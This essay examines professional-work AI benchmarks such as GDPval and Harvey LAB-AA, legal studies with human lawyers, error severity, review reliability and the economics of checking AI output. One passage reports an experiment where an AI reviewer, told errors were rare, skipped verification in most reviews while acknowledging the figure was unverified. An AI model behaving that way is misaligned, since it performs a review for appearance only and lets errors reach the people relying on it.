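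### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fair test would have evaluators judge the same deliverables in two ways. One model, in one agent harness, would do 50 GDPval tasks and 50 projects from the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators from the relevant occupations, all with the same time limit, would be randomly split into two groups. The first group would see the AI's and the professional's work without labels and choose the better one or call a tie. The second would see one unlabelled deliverable, from either the AI or the professional, and say whether a reasonable client would accept it.

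The results might look like this invented example:

| | Wins or ties against the professional | AI deliverable accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval tasks | 85% | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index projects | 25% | 20% |

Here, changing the question lowers the score by 20 points on GDPval tasks and 5 on the index's projects. Changing the work lowers it by 60 points under one question and 45 under the other, so the work would be the main cause. If changing the question lowered the score more than changing the work, GDPval's win rates would include a lot of unusable work. With 50 tasks in each set, the standard error of each percentage is at most about seven points, which is small enough to investigate what causes a gap of almost 80 points.

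The second group's verdicts on the professionals' work are essential, because if evaluators accept only 75% of it, a 65% acceptance rate for the AI is close to the human level. A third group could answer the index's original question with the freelancer's work labelled, to show whether evaluators are harsher when they know the source. Separating the effects of length and file format would require more work, such as comparing short and long video jobs from both tests.

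With three evaluators per deliverable, the two main groups would need 900 individual verdicts. At one hour per verdict and GDPval's minimum rate of $40 an hour, these would cost about $36,000. The index's owners would have to take part because most of its projects are private. OpenAI could get part of the answer more cheaply by asking GDPval's graders, after each comparison, whether they would accept each deliverable as it stands.

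## What the results say about law and other professions

GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval is an average over 44 occupations, from concierges to nurses, so a law firm can't use it to judge how well the model drafts a memo. Law is a good field for seeing what such an average leaves out, because several companies and universities have run separate tests of legal work, some with human lawyers.

### One of GDPval's legal tasks

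*AI models are already as good as experts at half of tasks* (Kahn, 2025) describes a GDPval task on Delaware company law. The founder and chief executive of a public company has majority control and wants the company to buy a private one that he also owns. The model must write a 3,500-word memo on the standard of review, meaning how closely a court would examine the deal.

Delaware courts normally leave business decisions to a company's directors. When a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, the courts start from a much stricter test called entire fairness, and the deal's defenders must show that the negotiations and the price were both fair. To avoid that test, the founder used to need approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders, but a March 2025 change to the statute made either one sufficient for most deals of this kind.

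A lawyer comparing two of these memos would need to check:

- whether each one names the right standard and explains what would change it;
- whether it describes the law as it stands now, including the 2025 change;
- whether the cases it cites exist and support the point;
- whether it applies the law to this founder and his two companies, or only summarises the law in general;
- whether it tells the board what to do, and when.

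A memo that told the founder to get both approvals would have been right in 2024, and its wording would not look wrong today. About two-thirds of GDPval's tasks have at least one reference file, but Kahn mentions none for this task, so a grader would have to look up the law.

GDPval's graders spent 109 minutes on average when they first reviewed a task. Reading two 3,500-word memos would take about half an hour. If each memo cited 20 cases and statutes, the remaining 80 minutes would leave two minutes per citation. A grader could confirm that a case exists in that time, but could rarely read enough of it to see whether it supports the argument.

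The tasks seem realistic. Patwardhan and colleagues quote an attorney who has been a partner at several large firms and found the legal tasks true to practice, with ambiguous facts, business goals alongside legal ones, and believable documents. But whoever wrote the request has already done part of the lawyer's job. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who must talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. In the Delaware task, nobody has to find out whether the founder controls a majority of the votes, or ask whether he should do the deal.

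Five public tasks also can't cover much of what lawyers do. The 30 tasks that Yang and colleagues took from Harvey's BigLaw Bench are split almost evenly between litigation and transactions. In one, the lawyer drafts questions for a first interview with a client who is being sued. In others, the lawyer charts the harms a witness described or lists questions for choosing a jury. Another task uses a warrant agreement, which gives its holder the right to buy shares. The lawyer must revise its indemnity clause, a promise to cover certain losses, to favour the client. A model could be very good at the Delaware memo and poor at planning an interview.

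### GDPval's results for legal occupations

Besides lawyers, GDPval includes compliance officers, private detectives, and supervisors of police and detectives. Patwardhan and colleagues plot a win rate for each occupation but don't discuss the lawyers' result. Kahn reports the occupations where models did especially well or badly in the first round. These don't include lawyers or compliance officers, but they do include private detectives, against whom Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 70% of its comparisons.

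The exact figure for lawyers wouldn't help a firm much. With only five tasks, its standard error is 10 to 15 percentage points, so a result of 50% would be compatible with a true rate of 30% or 70%. The first-round models are also more than a year old, and the later scores in OpenAI's announcements combine all the occupations.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) covers legal work in much more detail. Each task consists of an instruction, a client's file, and a work product that a lawyer would review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas.

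In a public example, one company plans to buy another. The model receives an internal memo and the target company's contracts, nearly 20 files in all, and has to write a Word report for the deal team on two kinds of clause. Change-of-control clauses may let a customer or lender end a contract when the company gets a new owner. Assignment clauses restrict the transfer of a contract to someone else.

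If the report overlooks a clause in one contract, the buyer could lose an important customer. A lawyer comparing two reports would notice the omission if only one report left the clause out, but if both did, the lawyer would have to read the contracts to find it. A rubric works well for this task because its author can list the clauses in advance. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark initial results* says the benchmark's rubrics specify the facts, conclusions, citations, structure and steps of analysis that an answer must include.

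The scoring is strict. Three AI judges mark every criterion, and the score for a task is the share of judges who find that the work meets all of them. If the separate hallucination check confirms a material error, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero. These are some of the results in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* from early December 2026, each at the model's highest listed effort setting:

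| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 | $8.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

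Muse Spark 1.3, which leads PRBench's legal ranking, meets more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but comes tenth among them. It averages more than one material error per task and is the model in this table most likely to put something false in a report, yet a firm that chose by the share of criteria met would pick it.

A model can meet 94% of criteria but pass only 21% of tasks because passing a task requires meeting every criterion. Suppose a task has 30 criteria and a model has a 94.4% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 30 is 0.944^30, or about 18%.

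A lawyer could quickly fix many of the deliverables that fail under this rule. A report missing one detail scores the same as a useless one, so the score is a poor measure of how much time the model would save. Artificial Analysis also charts how often models miss no more than one or two criteria, which is more relevant to a firm that plans to have a lawyer revise everything. It doesn't report how human lawyers would score, but they would be unlikely to meet every criterion on all 120 tasks.

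With 120 tasks, the margin of error on the leader's score is about seven points either way, so its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could be due to chance. Each practice area has only five tasks, so completely passing one more task adds 20 points to a model's score in that area. A tax or bankruptcy team therefore can't use the results for its own area to choose a model.

Models' performance may well vary by practice area, though, and a single score for "law" would hide that. In *Frontier AI Models Struggle With Complex Legal Tasks, Benchmarking Study Finds*, Sherman reports on a test by the company Percipient in which most models did well on simpler tasks but struggled to average more than 84 points out of 100 on insurance coverage and 62 on employment law.

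Scores were similarly low on the first version of Harvey LAB-AA. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led in July with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models didn't fully pass a single task. That version had one AI judge and no hallucination check, so the rise from 14.2% to 20.8% doesn't measure progress.

### The legal tasks in APEX-Agents

Scores are much higher in *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI. Its APEX-Agents test covers corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. The tasks would take a professional several hours, and the agents work with documents, spreadsheets and email in Google's office software. In the latest results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

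These scores combine the three fields, so a model could reach 75% by doing very well in banking and less well in law. Claude Opus 5.5 is second on APEX-Agents and first on GDPval-AA, but it isn't among the top 15 entries on Harvey LAB-AA. A legal team therefore shouldn't choose a model from a general ranking of office work. These rankings don't prove that Opus is weak at law, because the tests differ in their tasks and in how strictly they score.

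### Tests that include human lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has published two reports that compare legal AI products with lawyers. Legaltech Monitor's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) describes the first, from February 2025. For that report, Vals AI tested products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on seven kinds of task drawn from large American law firms, including extracting information from documents and answering questions about them. The tools did at least as well as the lawyers in many of the tasks and were much faster.

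Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that an automated system graded the work without information about who had produced it. The lawyers came from Cognia Law, an outside legal services provider. They may have been very capable, but the results compare the tools only with those lawyers, and a specialist at one of the large firms might have done better or worse.

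The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, covers legal research. It tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, and marked the answers against a rubric. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* summarises the results. All four products were at least as accurate as lawyers doing traditional manual research, and their overall scores were within four points of each other. The lawyers apparently worked without AI, so the report doesn't make the comparison that would be more useful to most firms, which is whether a lawyer using one of these tools does better than the tool alone.

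Harvey has its own system for pairwise comparison. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) explains that lawyers compare two outputs, say which they prefer, if either, and give their reasons. Harvey uses the system to compare its assistant with earlier versions and with general models. The results could help a buyer choose between products, although Harvey sells one of them. They can't show whether any of the products matches a lawyer, because none of the outputs being compared is a person's work.

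#### Sixteen law professors

The largest blind comparison of legal answers comes from teaching. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors of contract law from 14 American law schools. The study went as follows:

1. The professors wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask in office hours, and the team chose 40 of them.
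2. Each professor answered some of the questions. Two Google systems answered them too: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM with access to the course textbook.
3. The professors compared pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They had to pick one, and could flag any answer as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or hinder learning.

In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. All 16 chose AI answers more often than human ones. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'. The AI's lead was about the same for questions with a clear answer as for hypothetical cases and questions of policy.

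This is strong evidence that the models could explain basic contract law well. The professors knew the subject, and the answers were short enough to read carefully. Longer answers tended to win, but the AI answers won more often than Salinas and colleagues estimated they would based on length, structure and other features of style alone.

The evidence that the professors shared a standard is less convincing for some types of question. Two judges who each pick the AI answer 75% of the time without reading the answers would agree about 62% of the time. The professors agreed on 77% of comparisons for policy questions, but only about 65% for hypotheticals and questions about legal doctrine. Much of their agreement on hypotheticals and doctrine could therefore come from the general preference for AI answers.

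The result also depended heavily on who wrote the human answers. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the two systems, so a study that recruited only one of them could have found anything from a tie to a 97% win rate for AI. GDPval has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each of its tasks has only one human deliverable.

Explaining doctrine to a student is also much easier than advising a client. The professors' questions came with no documents, and nobody was going to act on the answers. An AI judge later ranked newer models on the same questions and put all of them above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. This extends the finding to more models but not to other kinds of legal work.

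Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, tested work closer to practice, including drafting, advice and research. Advanced law students rated the work of the models and a junior lawyer. These students may be less likely than an experienced lawyer to notice what an answer leaves out.

### What a quick preference can miss

Even practising attorneys are often wrong when they compare legal work. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, individual attorneys chose the answer designed to be better only about 67% of the time, although combining their verdicts recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Combining verdicts removes random mistakes but doesn't help when every grader overlooks the same thing, which can easily happen in law with citations, jurisdictions and deadlines.

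A false citation can look just like a real one. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 the researchers found that specialist legal tools still made things up in at least one in six queries, compared with 58% to 82% for general chatbots in an earlier study.

Today's models are much better, and the best ones on Harvey LAB-AA make about three material errors per 100 tasks. But the error check covers only the client's documents, so someone still has to look up the cases.

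**Law from the wrong jurisdiction** is harder to spot because it may be real and correctly described. The Australian law firm Allens uses the term "cross-jurisdiction infection" for cases where a model answers an Australian question with rules from a larger country. Allens tested older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jurisdiction also matters when choosing graders. OpenAI matched graders to tasks by occupation, and its experts came mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The GDPval paper doesn't mention matching them by jurisdiction, and an English solicitor could easily miss an error about Delaware law.

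Sometimes the client has the jurisdiction wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a task about a company that services silos and believes it operates only in Alabama. A log in the files shows its crews at work in five states, so it may owe tax outside Alabama too. A model that accepts the client's description could write a clear and accurate memo on Alabama tax, and a grader who hasn't read the log might prefer it.

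Advice can be correct in every sentence and still **miss a deadline**. In another of Surge AI's tasks, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates qualify, but she could lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time.

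A grader who compared Astra's answer with Opus's would see the deadline warning in Opus's and probably notice that Astra's lacked it. If the grader instead compared two of Astra's answers, or one of them with a professional's deliverable that also omitted the warning, they would see nothing to suggest that a deadline existed.

The remedy takes little effort. Before opening either deliverable, the grader should read the file and write down which law applies, which dates matter and what the client needs to know but hasn't asked. For work that relies on cases or statutes, someone should also check the citations the conclusion depends on. The grader should choose between the deliverables only after these steps, because a grader who has already chosen the better-looking memo has less reason to keep looking for faults in it.

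### GDPval by sector, file type and length

In GDPval's first round, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale. In some other sectors every model had a low win rate, and Kahn reports that manufacturing was generally the worst.

A sector with five occupations has 25 public tasks, which gives its win rate a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points. Two sectors would have to differ by about 13 to 19 points before the difference was clearly more than chance. Each sector also mixes very different jobs. Government, for example, includes both compliance officers and recreation workers.

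The results by file type vary even more. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these win rates for Claude Opus 4.1:

| Type of deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| Excel | 45% |
| PDF | 46% |
| PowerPoint | 48% |
| Other | 50% |

GPT-5 did somewhat better on plain text, with 22%, and reached 36% on Excel files and 49% on other formats. The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design influenced the graders, and that models lose this advantage when they submit plain text.

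That may be part of the explanation, but a lawyer shouldn't conclude from it that models write badly. PDF, Excel and "other" files make up more than 80% of the deliverables, so plain text and PowerPoint together make up less than a fifth, and the 14% comes from a fairly small number of tasks. Those tasks also come from different occupations. GPT-5 scored 75% for editors, whose work is mostly text, which would be surprising if it were just bad at writing. OpenAI could test The Decoder's explanation by giving graders the same memo as plain text and as a formatted PDF.

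Patwardhan and colleagues also found that win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A model has more chances to make a mistake in a long task, and one mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. For a lawyer, this suggests that models will do worse than their GDPval average on a long memo and better on a short letter.

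However, the longer tasks may come from occupations where models do badly for other reasons. Comparing short and long tasks within an occupation would separate the two explanations, but five tasks are too few for that. The decline may also have shrunk since 2025, because the newer models on the Remote Labor Index do no worse on long projects than on short ones.

### Finance and health

GDPval covers five occupations in finance and five in health care. It also covers accountants and pharmacists but assigns them to other sectors. According to Kahn, the models in the first round did badly on pharmacists' tasks.

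The tasks in these fields mostly involve documents. Patwardhan and colleagues quote a nurse with 18 years' experience, who said the health care tasks required a keen ear for the physician's words, clinical accuracy and professional formatting. These are skills for writing up clinical information, so a high win rate would suggest that a model could help a hospital with its records, but it wouldn't show that the model can assess a patient.

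Other tests in these fields use marking criteria instead of comparisons with a professional. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, which uses rubrics written by physicians. HealthBench can show that an answer includes advice to go to hospital when the person needs it. But a clinic couldn't tell from a model's score of 60% whether its own doctors would have scored 50% or 90% on the same conversations.

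In finance, the scores depend heavily on how strict the test is. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61.8% on Mercor's accounting test but 9.2% on Surge AI's tax test, where the highest score is Claude Sonnet 5.5's 10.8%. Surge AI counts an attempt as a success only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, and the agent has to find the relevant information in a median of 30 files per task. An accounting firm that saw only one of these results could conclude either that Opus does most accounting tasks well or that it almost never completes one properly.

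The tax test should count for more than GDPval when choosing a model for tax work, because it includes the conflicting records and unasked questions that GDPval's full briefings remove. But it has only 50 tasks and no human score. Giving ten of those tasks to experienced tax advisers, with the same files and a realistic time limit, would show whether 10.8% is far below professional work or professionals also miss the 95% mark.

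### Why the occupations can't be ranked

Kahn lists results by occupation, which could be used to rank jobs by how well AI can do them. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 81% of its comparisons for counter and rental clerks, 76% for shipping clerks, and 70% for software developers. GPT-5 reached 79% for sales managers. All the models did badly on film, video and sound work, including producing, directing and editing.

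Chance alone could produce a list like this. If Claude's true win rate were 47.6% in all 44 occupations, and each result had a standard error of 10 to 15 points, the highest result would typically be between 70% and 81%, and the lowest between about 15% and 26%. The true rates almost certainly differ, but an 81% at the top of the list isn't evidence that rental clerks' work is easier for AI than lawyers' work.

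If seven models all do badly in one occupation, that doesn't show the occupation is hard for AI, because all seven were judged on the same five tasks against the same five human deliverables. Those tasks may have been unusually difficult, or the professionals unusually good. The study of law professors shows how much this matters.

A model can also score low because of limits in its tools. In 2025, Claude couldn't take in audio or video files directly, and GPT-5 couldn't take in audio. These limits are a good reason to expect poor results on video editing, and they make the low scores for film and sound work more believable than most of the other differences. The scores could rise quickly once a model can open the files, even if its judgment doesn't improve.

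Finally, professionals graded work in their own field, and some fields may be stricter than others. If pharmacists reject any document with a wrong dose but editors forgive a clumsy sentence, the two occupations could have very different win rates for work of similar quality.

The public tasks are more useful than the ranking. A compliance manager can read the five tasks for compliance officers in about an hour and see how many resemble the department's own work. If most do, they are good examples to follow when writing another 25 or more from recent cases. Results on those new tasks would be a far more reliable guide for that department than the position of compliance officers in OpenAI's chart.

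## Deciding what a score permits in high-stakes work

A model can win most of its comparisons and still make rare but dangerous mistakes. Suppose a hospital has a model write 100 discharge letters, and doctors prefer 90 of them to those written by a colleague. One of the other ten doubles a patient's dose of a blood thinner. The win rate is 90%, and it would be the same if that letter's only fault were a bad layout. A letter with such a dosing error could even count as a win if the doctor who graded it didn't check the dose.

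### How serious GPT-5's losses were

The experts who reviewed some of GPT-5's losing deliverables for OpenAI also rated how bad those deliverables were. Patwardhan and colleagues report some of the shares below, and the rest are calculated by subtraction.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the human's work was stronger | About 48% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, for example incoherent or irrelevant | About 26% |
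| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |
| Model better | The new expert disagreed with the original verdict | About 23% |

Most of the losing work was therefore usable. But GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if 3% of those losses were catastrophic, about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. An organisation that used 100 of these deliverables without checking them would have an 84% chance of at least one catastrophe.

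The 1.8% is a rough figure and could be too low, because the experts didn't rate the deliverables that won. They didn't rate the professionals' work for severity either, so nobody knows whether the professionals would have done better. The catastrophic category is also broad, including both insulting a customer, which an apology might put right, and giving advice that could injure someone.

### How much time and money a model saves

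Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the savings from a simple workflow. A professional gives the task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the task takes a professional without AI, and w the model's win rate. Every task takes M and R, and the share that fails review, 1 − w, takes H as well. For GPT-5, this gives

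4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

A professional working without the model takes 404 minutes on the average task. GPT-5 alone is about 90 times as fast, but when someone has to review its work and redo the failures, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast.

The workflow saves time only if wH is greater than M + R. The break-even win rate is therefore (M + R)/H, or 113.5/404, which is about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, so using it would have slowed the work.

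The same formula also gives the average cost. GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per task, the review $86 and the professional's work $361. The workflow therefore costs about $307 per task on average, $54 less than having the professional do the work alone.

If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time falls to (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes, and the speed-up rises to 1.39. This assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 fails because it can't read a particular file, for example, further attempts will mostly waste the reviewer's time.

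The formula probably overestimates the time spent on failures, because it includes redoing every losing deliverable from scratch, although experts rated about 71% of them either acceptable or better than the human's. If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the average time would drop to about 185 minutes and the speed-up would be 2.2. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that even if no deliverable ever needed fixing, this workflow could be at most 3.56 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

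That review time is approximate because it comes from graders who were comparing two deliverables. A reviewer at work would usually read only one but might need to check it more carefully.

### Adding the cost of a catastrophe

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Adding it gives

saving per task = wH − M − R − q(1 − d)L

Here all the amounts are in dollars, q is the share of deliverables with a catastrophic error, d is the share of those errors that review catches, and L is the loss from each one that gets through. With GPT-5's figures and no errors caught, the saving is zero when

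L = $54 / 0.018 = $3,000

If review catches nine in ten catastrophic mistakes, the break-even loss is $30,000. A missed filing deadline or a wrong dose could easily cost more than that, while an embarrassing error in an internal slide deck probably wouldn't. Strictly, q should be the difference between the model's rate and the professional's, since people make catastrophic mistakes too. If professionals made them in 0.5% of unaided tasks and all of them got through, the $3,000 break-even loss would rise to about $4,100.

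This illustration uses 2025 data. No severity study exists for GPT-5.5, the latest model for which OpenAI has published a win rate against professionals, so the table uses two assumptions about catastrophic errors. One keeps them at 1.8% of all deliverables, and the other at 3% of losses, so that they become rarer as the win rate rises. Both cases assume that other costs and times stay the same and that review catches no errors.

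| Win rate | Speed-up | Saving before catastrophes | Break-even loss at 1.8% of deliverables | Break-even loss at 3% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | $54 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 50% | 1.28 | $94 | $5,100 | $6,200 |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | 1.75 | $169 | $9,200 | $19,400 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 2.32 | $220 | $12,000 | $48,500 |

The win rates include ties, which makes sense here because work that equals a professional's doesn't need redoing. Newer models may cost more than 76 cents per task, but a few extra dollars would hardly change the results.

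At GPT-5.5's win rate, the break-even loss is four times higher under one assumption than under the other. A buyer would therefore learn more from a new severity study than from a win rate a few points higher.

The rate of catastrophic errors can also change which model is the better choice. Suppose one model wins 85% of its comparisons and makes a catastrophic error in 1% of its deliverables, while another wins 70% and makes such an error in 0.1%. The first model saves about $54 more per task before counting the cost of catastrophic errors. But if each undetected catastrophic error costs more than about $6,000, the second model saves more.

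Lijo applies similar reasoning to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is about nine minutes longer than the whole task took without AI.

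### How often reviewers catch errors

The $30,000 figure assumes that review catches nine out of ten catastrophic errors. No study has tested this on GDPval's deliverables, but research on other kinds of work suggests that reviewers often catch far fewer.

The most worrying results come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

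These figures shouldn't be applied directly to hospitals, because the AI system was simulated and its 30% error rate in the main set was high. But the experiment shows that even experts can follow bad advice on a case they would probably have judged correctly without it.

People also seem to defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This matters for the kind of work GDPval covers because checking a long memo or a spreadsheet takes much more effort than checking a short answer. The review also reports that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

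In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. A reviewer who caught 44% of GPT-5's catastrophic errors would raise the break-even loss from $3,000 to only about $5,300. Catastrophic errors may be easier to notice than wrong ratings, but some, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dosage table, can be hard to see.

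Review by several people isn't always enough either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that was later overturned on appeal. Each may have assumed that someone else had looked them up.

#### Using AI as a second reviewer

AI can help with checking, especially if an organisation uses more than one system. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Litvak had made all seven of the remaining errors by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. The lease memos' missing warning about unpaid rent was also an omission. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it isn't clear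 how much time a person would spend dismissing them.

The choice of system matters a great deal. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems found more than half of even the subtle errors, while two open models built to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all the errors.

#### What reviewers believe about the model

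A high benchmark score could make reviewers less careful. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs of nine figures each. The reviewer could look up each figure in the companies' accounts. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure.

The reviewer found every wrong figure when Lijo told it the true error rate. When told that only 3% of briefs had errors, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. It often noted that the rate was unverified and still checked nothing.

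The experiment used one AI model that had explicit instructions about costs, so people may behave differently. But reviewers can check a model's work without knowing that it beats professionals 85% of the time, and it seems safer not to tell them.

Lijo also calculates when checking is worthwhile. If κ is the average time needed to find an error, r the time to fix it, and c the time lost if it gets through, checking pays only when the share of faulty drafts is above

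κ / (c − r)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, and loses 600 minutes if it gets through, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. Above that threshold, a reviewer who wants to minimise total time will check less as the AI improves. In Lijo's model, about 0.85% of drafts then go out with an error whether the AI gets 2% or 20% of them wrong, so a better AI would make the work faster but no more accurate. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as at most one important error per draft, but it's a good reason to measure errors in the finished work as well as in the AI's drafts.

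Shorter reviews can cost more than they save. Suppose an organisation halves the time it spends reviewing GPT-5's work, which saves $43 per task, but its reviewers then catch 70% of catastrophic errors instead of 90%. The shorter review is worthwhile only if missing a catastrophic error costs less than about $12,000.

### How consistent models are across repeated tries

A model that did a task well in a test may not do it well every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

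| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on a single try but by more than 29 when every answer has to be right. Refusals, which count as failures, account for about four points of Opus's shortfall.

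If errors were random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. Astra does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions it nearly always gets wrong. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

These two kinds of failure need different precautions. If a model always misreads a certain kind of chart, trying again won't help, but the organisation can discover the problem and stop giving the model those charts. Occasional errors are harder to predict, and a test with one attempt per task can easily miss them. Running the model several times and comparing the answers will often reveal them.

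Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had trouble with, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The models also had no tools. For these reasons, the percentages don't show how often a model would fail at professional work. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, and nobody tested how consistent they were over repeated tries.

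GDPval's three deliverables per task could similarly show on how many tasks all three were acceptable. A hospital or law firm would want to know this as well as the average win rate.

### Do higher scores lead businesses to use AI more?

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, compares GDPval results with model use in 19 types of department among ChatGPT's business customers. The share of requests going to OpenAI's most capable models tended to grow faster in the types of department where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34.

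That is a weak relationship. Squaring the correlation gives 0.12, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Mokski and Sarkar say that benchmarks may help forecast usage but don't account for everything that affects it.

Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. But people may use a model more because it is convenient, their employer encourages it or it has become the default. The figures don't show whether the work was correct or how much time people spent fixing it.

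A GDPval score is even weaker grounds for cutting jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues say they do not intend their results to inform decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay.

### A procedure for a firm

An organisation that wants to use AI for important work can test it on that work. The numbers below suit a law firm that is considering a model for one kind of memo, such as advice to tenants on ending a lease. Other organisations can use the same steps.

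1. **Choose the tasks.** Draw about 60 requests at random from recent files, with their original wording and documents. Add a few cases in which something went wrong in the past, but report their results separately, because they aren't typical.

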